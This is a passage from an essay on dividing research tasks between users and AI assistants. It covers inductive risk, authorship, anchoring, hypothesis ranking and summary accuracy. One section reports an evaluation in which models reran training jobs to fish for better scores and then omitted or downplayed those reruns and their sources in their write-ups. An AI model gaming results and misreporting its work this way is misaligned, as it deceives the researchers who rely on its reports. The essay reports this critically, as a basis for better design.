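4. If an error would do harm, can the user judge the matter herself? If she can, she and the assistant both work on it and compare results. If she can't, she finds another expert, or relies on the assistant and says so when she reports the conclusion.

Value judgments are the first to leave with the user because greater accuracy doesn't settle them. An assistant that predicts dementia better than any epidemiologist still can't learn from the data whether a patient should accept two years of nausea for a somewhat better chance of keeping her memory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws a similar line when it classifies real conversations with language models. It separates help with code, data analysis or reports from value-laden work, provided that the user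 makes the substantive decisions about content. HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark covered later, tests whether assistants leave important decisions to users.

The work of checking depends on the kind of error. Elicit's reported rates for abstracts are 97% of relevant papers kept and 93% of irrelevant ones rejected. If 60 of 2,000 abstracts were relevant, the software would pass about 194 papers, of which 136 would be irrelevant, and the user could weed those out by reading the 194. She would have to go through the other 1,806 to find the two relevant papers that the software wrongly rejected. Reading a random tenth of the rejected abstracts would give her about a 19% chance of finding at least one.

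It takes less work to check whether the software keeps 20 papers that she already knows are relevant. If it found only 80% of relevant papers, it would have about a 1% chance of keeping all 20. This check works less well if the 20 are famous papers that any search would find.

The question about expertise is included because being human shouldn't be enough to give a user the final say. A user who can't tell a good reading of a study from a bad one will usually make the result worse if she overrules a more reliable assistant. This is the argument for deferring to the assistant. She can still treat its output as one reason among others, as Lange suggests, but she may have few other reasons to consider.

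Which judgments should stay with the user will change as assistants improve. Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, say that language models struggle to establish whether a research problem is truly open or worth sustained work. They also acknowledge the objection that claims about what AI can't do quickly become outdated. A good enough search can settle the factual question of whether a problem is open, but not whether a laboratory should spend its next three years on it, because that depends on what the laboratory's members and funders care about.

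A designer sometimes has reason to leave the user more work than the four questions would. According to *Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning with AI, delegation can preserve learning if the learner still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as acceptable evidence, but it undermines learning when those functions "silently migrate to the system". A doctoral student may therefore need to do some tasks herself that her supervisor can sensibly delegate.

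### One literature review, function by function

Here is the procedure applied to a review of whether GLP-1 drugs lower the risk of dementia, for a user with some training in epidemiology.

| Function | Who does it | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the patients, comparison and outcome | User | It depends on what she wants to know, and for whom |
| Searching databases | Assistant | She can test the search with papers she knows |
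| Writing the inclusion criteria | Both | The assistant drafts; she decides which errors to risk |
| Applying the criteria | Assistant | Wrong inclusions are cheap to spot, and she samples for missed papers |
| Copying out sample sizes and results | Assistant | A link to the passage makes each figure quick to check |
| Judging whether the groups were comparable | Both | A mistake could reverse the conclusion, and checking takes expertise |
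| Combining the results statistically | Assistant | A program can rerun the calculation |
| Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to act on | User | It depends on the cost of each kind of mistake |

Several of these rows would change for another user. Someone without training in epidemiology couldn't usefully share the judgment about comparability, and would do better to ask an epidemiologist. The row on statistics applies only after someone has chosen a method. That choice belongs with the shared functions, because two defensible methods can give different answers.

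When the user and the assistant both work on a function, the user has to do more than approve the assistant's output. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician, describes how he does this in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He lets models attempt proofs, and sees no good reason to allow them a minor lemma but not the main theorem. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. The models' objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

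An agent that runs the whole review from a single request still performs all eight functions. If it shows a research plan beforehand, the user can change the question and the criteria. But the judgment about comparability comes up only during the run, so the agent has to report it separately or stop at a checkpoint, where the user must examine an output before the work continues.

### How values enter factual conclusions

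The last row of the table concerns a question of fact, whether a drug helps or harms people. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that answering such a question also takes a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

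Suppose that the literature review turns up a possible side effect, and that the assistant puts the probability that the drug causes it at *p*. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, in which patients give up a useful drug for nothing, and *M* the cost of missing a real harm. Declaring harm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not declaring it has an expected cost of *pM*. Declaring harm is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

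*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. With *p* = 0.3 and the cost of a false alarm set to 1, the result depends on *M*:

| | Equal costs (*M* = 1) | Missed harm nine times as costly (*M* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of declaring harm | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected cost of not declaring it | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Better choice | Do not declare harm | Declare harm |

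Two people can accept the same studies and the same probability, make no mistake in reasoning, and reach opposite conclusions. An assistant that reports only "no established harm" has chosen a threshold for its user, probably without telling her there was a choice.

So the assistant should give the user the probability and the consequences of each choice, and let the user set the threshold. In 1,000 cases like this one, declaring harm every time would produce about 700 false alarms, and never declaring it would miss about 300 real harms. The assistant can also calculate how many times worse a missed harm must be than a false alarm to justify declaring harm. This is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability of harm, or about 2.3 here. The user then only needs to decide whether a missed harm would be more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easier than choosing a threshold without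 a reference point.

The same calculation shows when the assistant's own uncertainty matters. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the critical ratio ranges from 4 down to 1.5. A user who thinks a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm can declare harm without a better estimate, but one who thinks it is twice as bad needs a better estimate to decide.

Handing over the probability resembles the answer that another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, gave Rudner in 1956. Jeffrey thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on them, which would keep values out of science. Rudner had already considered this move and argued that settling on a probability of 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, so scientists must still decide how much evidence is enough.

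Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as benign, so a pathologist risks overstating or understating the danger before anyone calculates a probability.

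An assistant makes many choices of this kind, such as whether to count mild memory loss as dementia. The user can't review them all, but the assistant can repeat the analysis with each choice reversed and report the ones that change the user's conclusion. If reversing one choice would lower the probability from 0.3 to 0.08, a user whose threshold is 0.1 needs to know, but a user whose threshold is 0.5 doesn't, because both values are below it.

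The user sets the threshold, but her preferences should not change the estimate. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguishes an indirect role for values, in which they help decide how much evidence is enough, from a direct role, in which they serve as reasons for the conclusion itself. She rejects the direct role in judging evidence. If a user says that false alarms worry her more than missed harms, the assistant should apply a higher threshold, but it should not lower the 0.3 estimate because she hopes the drug is safe.

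The user is also not always the right person to set the threshold. If she is reviewing the drug for a health agency, patients will bear the consequences, and the agency may already have a rule about how much evidence of harm calls for a warning. If it does, the assistant should find the rule and show what it implies.

### What a person takes on by asserting something

Once the user has published a conclusion, other people can hold her to it. The philosophical account of this goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, whose "space of reasons" appeared earlier in the argument that model outputs are not knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that even a report like "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker knows that her reports are reliable signs of green things. On this view, a thermometer's reading isn't knowledge, however accurate, because the thermometer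 can't offer its own reliability as a reason.

Robert Brandom built a theory of language on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, asserting something means undertaking a commitment. Suppose the user publishes the claim that no trial has shown GLP-1 drugs to prevent dementia. She is committed to what follows from it, so she can't call the benefit proven in a grant application. If someone challenges the claim, she must show that she is entitled to it or withdraw it. She also lets other people repeat it on her authority and refer any challenges back to her.

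Brandom compares a person with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, but the person also knows that whatever is red is coloured and isn't green. For Brandom, her remark is a claim because she understands such connections.

An assistant makes it difficult for a user to pass a challenge back. If she repeats a claim only because it was in the assistant's report, and a critic asks for reasons, she needs someone who will supply them. She can point to a study the assistant found, which the researchers who wrote it then have to defend. She can also argue that the assistant is reliable on such questions, but she has to defend that argument herself. Both responses are much easier if the report keeps the source and reasoning for each claim.

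Several writers say that the assistant's output can't carry a commitment of its own. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, holds that a model can't understand, justify or defend claims and isn't the kind of agent that can bear responsibility. Pennock (2024) reaches a similar position by asking what authorship is for. He thinks a scientific author's main task, more than writing the paper, is to authorise it as a fair representation of the evidence. AI might find unknown references or analyse original data, he says, but it is "not yet able to take responsibility for the research in an ethical sense."

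Brandom's own account can support the affirmative answer, because it explains commitment through what people in a conversation hold one another to, without appealing to consciousness. A current model can draw consequences from a claim, respond to a challenge and withdraw the claim when given a good objection. Mirończuk's statement that models can't justify or defend anything therefore seems too strong, unless he means that only a conscious being can. If people kept track of a model's claims and the model stayed consistent with them, a follower of Brandom would have some reason to count it as a participant.

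I find the doubts about consequences harder to answer than the doubts about ability. A model that withdraws a claim in one conversation may repeat it in the next. A better memory could fix that, but the model would still have no reputation to lose and no way to compensate someone who relied on it. The company that runs the model has both, which may be a reason to hold the company responsible.

The designer doesn't have to wait for this dispute to be settled. When two people sign a paper, each is answerable for what she signed. Even if a machine could commit itself to claims as a co-author, the user would still be answerable for her part.

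### How researchers divide the work now

In *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, Yang and Ma (2026) use interviews with 31 academics from different regions and disciplines to identify five types of relationship with AI: epistemic abstention, instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration and authority displacement. These range from keeping AI out of one's intellectual work to letting it take over authority. The types differ in how people assess and trust the AI, and in how they see their own position as knowers. Interviews with 31 people can't show how common each type is. Yang and Ma stress that the relationships depend on the practice at hand, which supports assigning work by function instead of giving each user one fixed mode.

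People's accounts of their habits can also differ from what they do, so it helps to watch them work. In the think-aloud study by Gautam, Choi and colleagues, nine of the 15 researchers said AI couldn't bear responsibility for core judgments about value, relevance and correctness. Ten used it only for organisational and supporting tasks, such as tracking decisions during a review or summarising a large body of papers. An associate professor who studies misinformation said she used AI for "very trivial, minor things" and never to formulate hypotheses.

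Some of these supporting tasks matter more than they seem to. A summary of a large literature determines which findings the reader learns about. One participant who used AI only for surface-level exploration gave "finding a research gap" as an example, but the choice of gap can determine what she works on for years. Another hesitated to use AI for literature reviews because she saw a review as a way to explain how her own work builds on earlier research.

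Eight of the 15 participants repeatedly checked names, publication years and citations by hand, which a program could do for them. All 15 relied on cues such as whether they knew a paper's authors. This shortcut is reasonable in one's own field but of little use to newcomers, who need the most help. The participants seem to have kept some tasks that were easy to check and handed over others that shaped their research, although a sample this small may not be typical.

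Mirończuk's article, published in October 2026, covers these cases by distinguishing routine from cognitive delegation. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, doesn't ordinarily affect the substance of the author's judgment. Cognitive delegation occurs when an author uses a model's output as a basis for deciding which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. The same task can be either. Having a model gather candidate references, for example, is routine if the author assesses each one and adds to the list where completeness matters, but becomes cognitive if she treats the list as the literature.

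Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation as long as the author keeps "authorial warrant", the capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim in her contribution, even if she couldn't produce the result from scratch. His practical test is whether she can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. For programming and analysis, she would ask herself "Can I explain the procedure?" For the framing of a project, she would ask "Is this still my research question?" He presents these questions as a proposal that nobody has yet validated empirically.

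Neil Levy, whom Mirończuk discusses, raises a difficulty for any such standard. In large scientific collaborations, often no human can answer for the whole paper, so the same inability can't by itself disqualify an AI from authorship. Mirończuk responds that contributors need to be able to defend only their own parts, so a statistician must be able to defend the statistics and a geneticist the genetics. This makes the standard workable for human teams, but it also means that each claim a model shaped needs a particular person who can defend it.

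Disclosing AI use doesn't establish this. An author can truthfully write that a model suggested her citations even if she hasn't read any of them. Disclosure was also rare in the research Mirończuk cites. About 70% of the journals examined had an AI policy, but only about 0.1% of the full texts published since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure.

### Who stands behind AI-made mathematics

The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to the research group Epoch AI (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Six per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution, which makes it less obvious whose results these are. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines a proof that emerges after hundreds or thousands of prompts. One person chooses the problem, guides the search and selects the final argument,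 while the AI generates the mathematical text.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, assigns both credit and responsibility to people. It says that when mathematicians publish work done with automated techniques, responsibility for its correctness and its citations "remains exclusively with the human authors." Its *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names. One signatory, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, supports several of the declaration's other points without reservation, but wrote in his comment on it that allowing only human authors is already unrealistic.

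STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to test whether authors understand what they submit. Its committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, the *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the submission. They may make substantive use of AI if they disclose it, and they must submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a listed author to appear and give the talk. Reviewers needn't watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

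A recorded talk is weak evidence that an author understands the work, since a model could have written the script. Answers to unexpected questions are harder to fake. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring and graduate education to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and less on papers alone. They expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would still credit individuals, but not for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. They would still get credit for contributions such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

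András Juhász of Oxford objects to keeping AI away from problems to preserve the human experience of solving them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on a mathematics blog, he compares this to cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value running experiments. He argues that anyone who wants to exclude AI should explain how the public benefits. His objection applies to a designer who reserves a function for the user merely because people have always performed it, but not to the Leiden or STOC rules, under which people may use AI and are expected to answer for the results.

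Standing behind a result can mean justifying the belief that it is true or explaining why it is true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, shows the difference. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, announced the proof in November in four pages, along with 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could defend that proof by reading it line by line. But an author can justify believing the theorem by citing Lean's check and confirming that the formal statement says what it should. Because this justification doesn't depend on trusting the model, it seems to satisfy Mirończuk's test for the claim that the theorem is true. To explain why it is true, someone has to find the ideas in the proof and learn them.

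A company that signed such a paper in place of a person would meet some of these demands. It could publish a correction, and its reputation would suffer if the result were wrong. Readers who want to understand the proof would still need to find a person who has studied it.

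## Offering hypotheses without settling the question

A user can take full responsibility for a conclusion and still have tested only the explanation her assistant suggested. Even before anyone believes a hypothesis, it influences which papers people look for, which measurements they make and when they stop looking. For example, if an assistant attributes a low rate of dementia to a drug's effect on the brain, the user will probably read about the drug's biology and may never ask how the hospitals diagnosed dementia.

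### Anchoring on the first idea

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one meets. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

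An assistant's suggestion can reasonably have some influence because it is at least relevant to the question, but it can also displace ideas the user would have had without it. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared writers who used a language model from the start with writers who first came up with ideas alone. Those who started with the model had ideas closer to the model's (a mean similarity score of 0.90 against 0.65) and wrote fewer supporting ideas (3.9 on average against 5.6), though the latter difference fell just short of statistical significance. The two groups' ideas did not differ significantly in variety, so the model seems to have changed which ideas people had more than how varied those ideas were.

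A user who stays close to the model's suggestion loses nothing if it is better than her own idea. But in research, she often has information the model lacks, such as how a particular clinic keeps its records, and an early suggestion may stop her from thinking of it.

### Stopping the search early

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and then tried triples like 8-10-12, which fit both their guess and the real rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 found it eventually. Those who tried more triples that conflicted with their guess tended to find the rule sooner.

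In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of the task in which a chatbot supplied the triples. This time the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the five versions of the chatbot.

| Triples the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
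|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which may have affected its score, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold difference.

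Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would go wrong here if she assumed the chatbot chose its examples at random. Suppose she is considering two rules: consecutive even numbers, or any three even numbers in increasing order. Using numbers up to 20, only 8 triples fit the first rule, while 120 fit the second. If the chatbot drew at random from the triples that obey the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 15 times as likely under the first rule as under the second, and two such triples would favour the first rule by 225 to 1. But a chatbot that looks for examples to match her guess can show her 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so seeing that triple gives her no evidence for either rule.

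A literature search can mislead in the same way. If a user asks for studies showing that GLP-1 drugs protect memory and gets five, that number reflects her request as well as the state of the evidence. An assistant can reduce the problem by searching for studies on whether the drugs affect memory, instead of only those showing a benefit, and by reporting what it found on each side.

Looking for confirming cases isn't always a mistake. As *Failing to Falsify* points out, if the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can still refute it. Number puzzles also differ greatly from research, where people have stronger prior beliefs and more at stake.

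### Similar ideas from a few models

An assistant can help each of its users and still leave a field with fewer ideas. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who could get story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) extended this to hypotheses in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They recruited 450 people and set four puzzles, one of which asked why stars might be disappearing from the night sky. They collected about 50 answers per puzzle for each way of dividing the work between person and model. Answers from people working alone included a massive cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the model's answers all involved dark matter.

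To see how variety changes as more people use AI, let *x* be the share of people who use it. Let *h* be the average difference between two unaided answers, *m* the difference between two AI-assisted answers, and *d* the difference between one of each. The average difference between two answers picked at random is then

(1 − *x*)²*h* + *x*²*m* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*d*.

With the invented values *h* = 0.6, *m* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.7, variety rises from 0.60 to 0.62 when a fifth of people use AI, then falls to 0.44 at four fifths and 0.30 when everyone does. The first users add ideas that nobody else had, and later users repeat them. A designer who studies one user at a time would miss this pattern.

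In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, variety fell most when people copied the model's answer. It was greatest when the model supplied ideas and a person wrote the final hypothesis, which on these puzzles produced more variety than people working alone. Variety was lower when those roles were reversed. Using five models with assorted personas instead of one model also increased variety in most settings. However, the participants were not scientists, and the researchers mostly simulated AI adoption by mixing answers from separate groups.

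Some evidence from AI research suggests that models' ideas also differ from specialists'. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave AI systems the literature behind existing papers and scored how closely their ideas matched the human ones. The mean score was 0.15 across all ideas and 0.29 for the best idea per paper, but the systems scored 0.65 at writing up findings they already had. A low match could mean that an idea is original or bad, so these scores don't show whether the systems would usefully widen the range of ideas in a field.

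### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may mistake a tool's ability to predict or explain something for their own understanding of it. They may also treat a tool as free of any point of view, or think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools.

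In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident on average, although 94% of them had not found the rule. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) describe how this could happen in research. A researcher offers a tentative premise, the model elaborates on it, and the researcher puts the elaboration into the next prompt as if it were established. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that some of the evidence for this loop comes from conversations about personal relationships.

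A list of ten hypotheses can look complete even if all ten concern a drug's biology. The assistant can point out this narrow focus and name explanations it left out, such as errors in the data.

### Asking for the user's own idea first

Asking the user for her idea before showing suggestions is a simple protection against anchoring, and some users prefer it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) studied teams listing the possible effects of AI systems. Participants who had enough time and ideas wanted to develop their own first. One participant said that under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said".

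In the same study, teams with a chatbot listed 48% more effects than teams without one and scored higher on six of eight measures of quality, though not on uniqueness or novelty. People's suggestions dealt more with long-term and systemic risks, while the chatbot's mostly concerned what the model could do. The two lists together cover a wider range of effects than either alone, provided that people write theirs before seeing the chatbot's.

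Asking for the user's idea first has two drawbacks. A newcomer may have no idea to offer and will find the request annoying. And once the assistant knows the user's guess, it may start collecting support for it, as the chatbot did with even numbers. To avoid the second problem, the user can write down her idea where the model can't see it, let the model generate its own, and then compare the two. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that she should also write the final hypothesis herself, since the variety of hypotheses depended heavily on who wrote the final version.

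### One hypothesis or several rivals

The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in 1890 that a scientist with only one theory develops a parent's affection for it and starts looking for facts that support it. He recommended keeping several working hypotheses at once. Comparing the hypotheses also shows which evidence is worth collecting, because an observation they all predict can't help anyone choose between them.

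But more hypotheses can leave the user worse off. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe a flood of alternatives that leaves a researcher "with more possibilities but no basis for choosing among them". Ye and colleagues found a similar risk in tools for generating research ideas and recommend pairing these tools with help in reflecting and setting priorities. Listing an explanation that has overwhelming support beside two weak ones may also create false balance and encourage the user to reject a correct answer, which is the underreliance discussed earlier.

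A reasonable rule is to include a rival hypothesis only if it is plausible enough to matter and some feasible observation would distinguish it from the others. The assistant can merge hypotheses that make the same predictions. If only one hypothesis remains, the assistant should offer it and explain why the alternatives failed.

### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, which ranks hypotheses in a tournament, has to handle a very large number of them. In one project it searched for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system generates hypotheses and narrows them down. One agent drafts hypotheses, simulates debates between experts, and looks for testable assumptions that would lead to a discovery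 if true. Scientists can also contribute their own hypotheses. A reviewing agent quickly discards flawed hypotheses, then checks the rest against the literature, and another agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates. The ranking agent often decides between two hypotheses by simulating a debate. Another agent finds recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for later rounds.

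The laboratory tests followed choices by people as well as by the system.

| Problem | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, with some earlier evidence | Oncologists picked five from the 30 top-ranked candidates | Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence for this leukaemia | Experts picked three from a new ranked list | One of the three, KIRA6, inhibited several kinds of leukaemia cell |
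| Treatments for liver scarring | Experts selected three top-ranked targets | Drugs for two of the three reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| How bacteria exchange DNA (the Imperial College case described earlier) | Researchers posed a question they had already answered | The matching hypothesis was the one the system ranked first |

These are good results for early-stage research, but they have limits. KIRA6 inhibited one type of leukaemia cell by half at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a non-cancerous control. Two other types needed 870 and 1,750, so the drug was less toxic to them than to the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues also caution that success in cells doesn't guarantee success in patients. And because the oncologists chose from a list the system had already ranked, the three successes out of five don't show how much the ranking and the oncologists each contributed.

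### What a ranking does to the user's judgment

Co-Scientist rates hypotheses by Elo, which predicts who will win the next comparison. On the usual scale, a hypothesis that leads another by *g* points has a chance of winning equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−*g*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means there is a 64% chance that the same judge, applying the same criteria, will prefer the higher-rated hypothesis again. This is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, although a user who sees "1,400" beside one idea and "1,300" beside another could easily read it that way.

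The ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist worked. Gottweis and colleagues report that the ratings seemed to agree with experts' preferences, but the evidence for this is thin. For 11 research goals, experts ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

A ranking also combines criteria that a user may want to consider separately. Co-Scientist's defaults include plausibility, novelty and testability. A laboratory looking for a surprising discovery would weigh these differently from a doctor who needs the most likely explanation, so the ranking partly reflects a value judgment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked scientists to judge hypotheses separately for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. An assistant could show the same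 three judgments and let the user sort by whichever she needs.

Position alone can influence people too. Bing Pan and colleagues tracked students' eyes during web searches (*In Google We Trust*, 2007) and secretly reversed the order of some Google results. The students still favoured the links at the top. Language models have a related weakness. Gottweis and colleagues found that the order of two hypotheses affected their ranking agent, and that making it stage a debate reduced the effect.

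Leaving 78,200 candidates unranked isn't practical, and it wastes useful information if the ranking is good. Suppose a top-ranked hypothesis has a 30% chance of succeeding and a low-ranked one 10%. A laboratory that can run three experiments should expect 0.9 successes from the top of the list and 0.3 from the bottom. A sensible compromise is to use the ranking to make a shortlist, then show it in random order with the reasons for and against each entry. After the user chooses, the assistant can reveal its ranking. Including a few low-ranked hypotheses would also let her check whether the ranking is worth following.

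### What each hypothesis should carry

For users to choose between hypotheses on the evidence, each one needs to come with four things.

A hypothesis's **assumptions** are whatever must be true for it to work, such as that doctors tested both groups of patients for dementia equally often. A user may be able to reject the hypothesis because she already knows that one of its assumptions is false.

**A prediction its rivals don't make.** "Patients on the drug will have fewer diagnoses" is useless if every explanation predicts it.

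Before anyone looks at the data, the assistant should state what result would refute its hypothesis, as a number where possible. Otherwise it is easy to explain away an unwelcome result.

The user needs to know whether a hypothesis comes from a published source, from her or from the model. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that over a long conversation, a paper's finding, the researcher's reading of it and the model's suggestion can become impossible to tell apart. A claim that a hypothesis is new needs a record of the search behind it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found a reported method for checking novelty in only 38% of them.

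All these details make suggestions longer, so an assistant could show the prediction and origin first, and the rest when the user clicks for more. In a quick brainstorm, the user may not need any of the details until they pick an idea to pursue.

### When models report on their own research

Researchers have good reason not to rely on a model's own account of where an idea came from or how well it worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a training method for language models. Epoch AI judged their methods against a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

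After an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement, yet both models' write-ups implied success. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs, and their working notes showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns.

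Repeating runs can make a useless method look effective because scores vary by chance. If the method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. A reader who sees only the best run can't tell this from a real gain.

The write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the work they drew on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised. It did not mention the source.

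This was a single task, and Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much the models were cheating and how much they were confused. But a user would need the omitted information to judge a hypothesis. The software that runs the experiments should therefore record every run and source automatically and attach that record to the result, so that the user doesn't depend on the model to mention them.

### From one explanation to three

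Suppose that a user studying GLP-1 drugs finds something odd in her hospital records. In the six months after starting the drugs, patients received 40% fewer dementia diagnoses than patients who started other diabetes drugs. Dementia usually develops over years, so six months seems too soon. An assistant might reply:

> The early drop shows that GLP-1 drugs act on the brain faster than expected. They preserve memory within months of the first dose by reducing inflammation.

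In this imaginary example, the reply names a mechanism, which makes it sound well supported, and it gives the user only one explanation to investigate. A better reply would set out three explanations and propose checking them by giving the same memory test to a sample of both groups when they start treatment and again a year later, with examiners who don't know which drug each patient takes.

| Explanation | What it assumes | Scores at the start | Scores a year later | Origin |
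|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug protects memory | It can act within months | Equal | Drug group ahead | Model's extrapolation from a study in mice |
| Doctors avoid the drug in patients who are becoming forgetful | Doctors notice early signs | Drug group ahead | Drug group ahead | Published criticism of similar studies |
| Patients on the drug get fewer memory checks | Their clinics test less often | Equal | Equal | Model's suggestion, no source found |

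Each explanation predicts a different pair of results, so the test can distinguish all three. Equal scores at both times would refute the first two explanations if the sample was large enough to detect a difference. If the drug group scored higher only after treatment began, that would count against the two explanations that don't predict this result.

The user can start with an easier check. If doctors were avoiding prescribing the drug to forgetful patients, the drug group should have fewer memory complaints in the records from the year before treatment. She may also know something that changes the list of hypotheses, such as that one clinic stopped entering dementia diagnoses when it switched software.

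If the drug group starts ahead on a memory test and its lead then grows, the drug might be helping, or the other group might include more people in the early stages of dementia, who decline faster than healthy people. The test couldn't tell these explanations apart, so the user would need a trial that assigns the drug at random.

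## Writing summaries that the user can check

To test an explanation, a user needs to know what other studies have found, and she will often learn this from an assistant's summary. A summary can mislead her even if every source in it is real. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested recent tools by having Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each summarize the same 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Every article cited in the summaries existed, but expert readers still found misattributed quotations, confused terms and claims that were too strong.

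### Findings stated too broadly

A summary can turn a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to check for three ways of broadening a conclusion.

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
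| From a group of patients to a general rule | After hip or knee surgery, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
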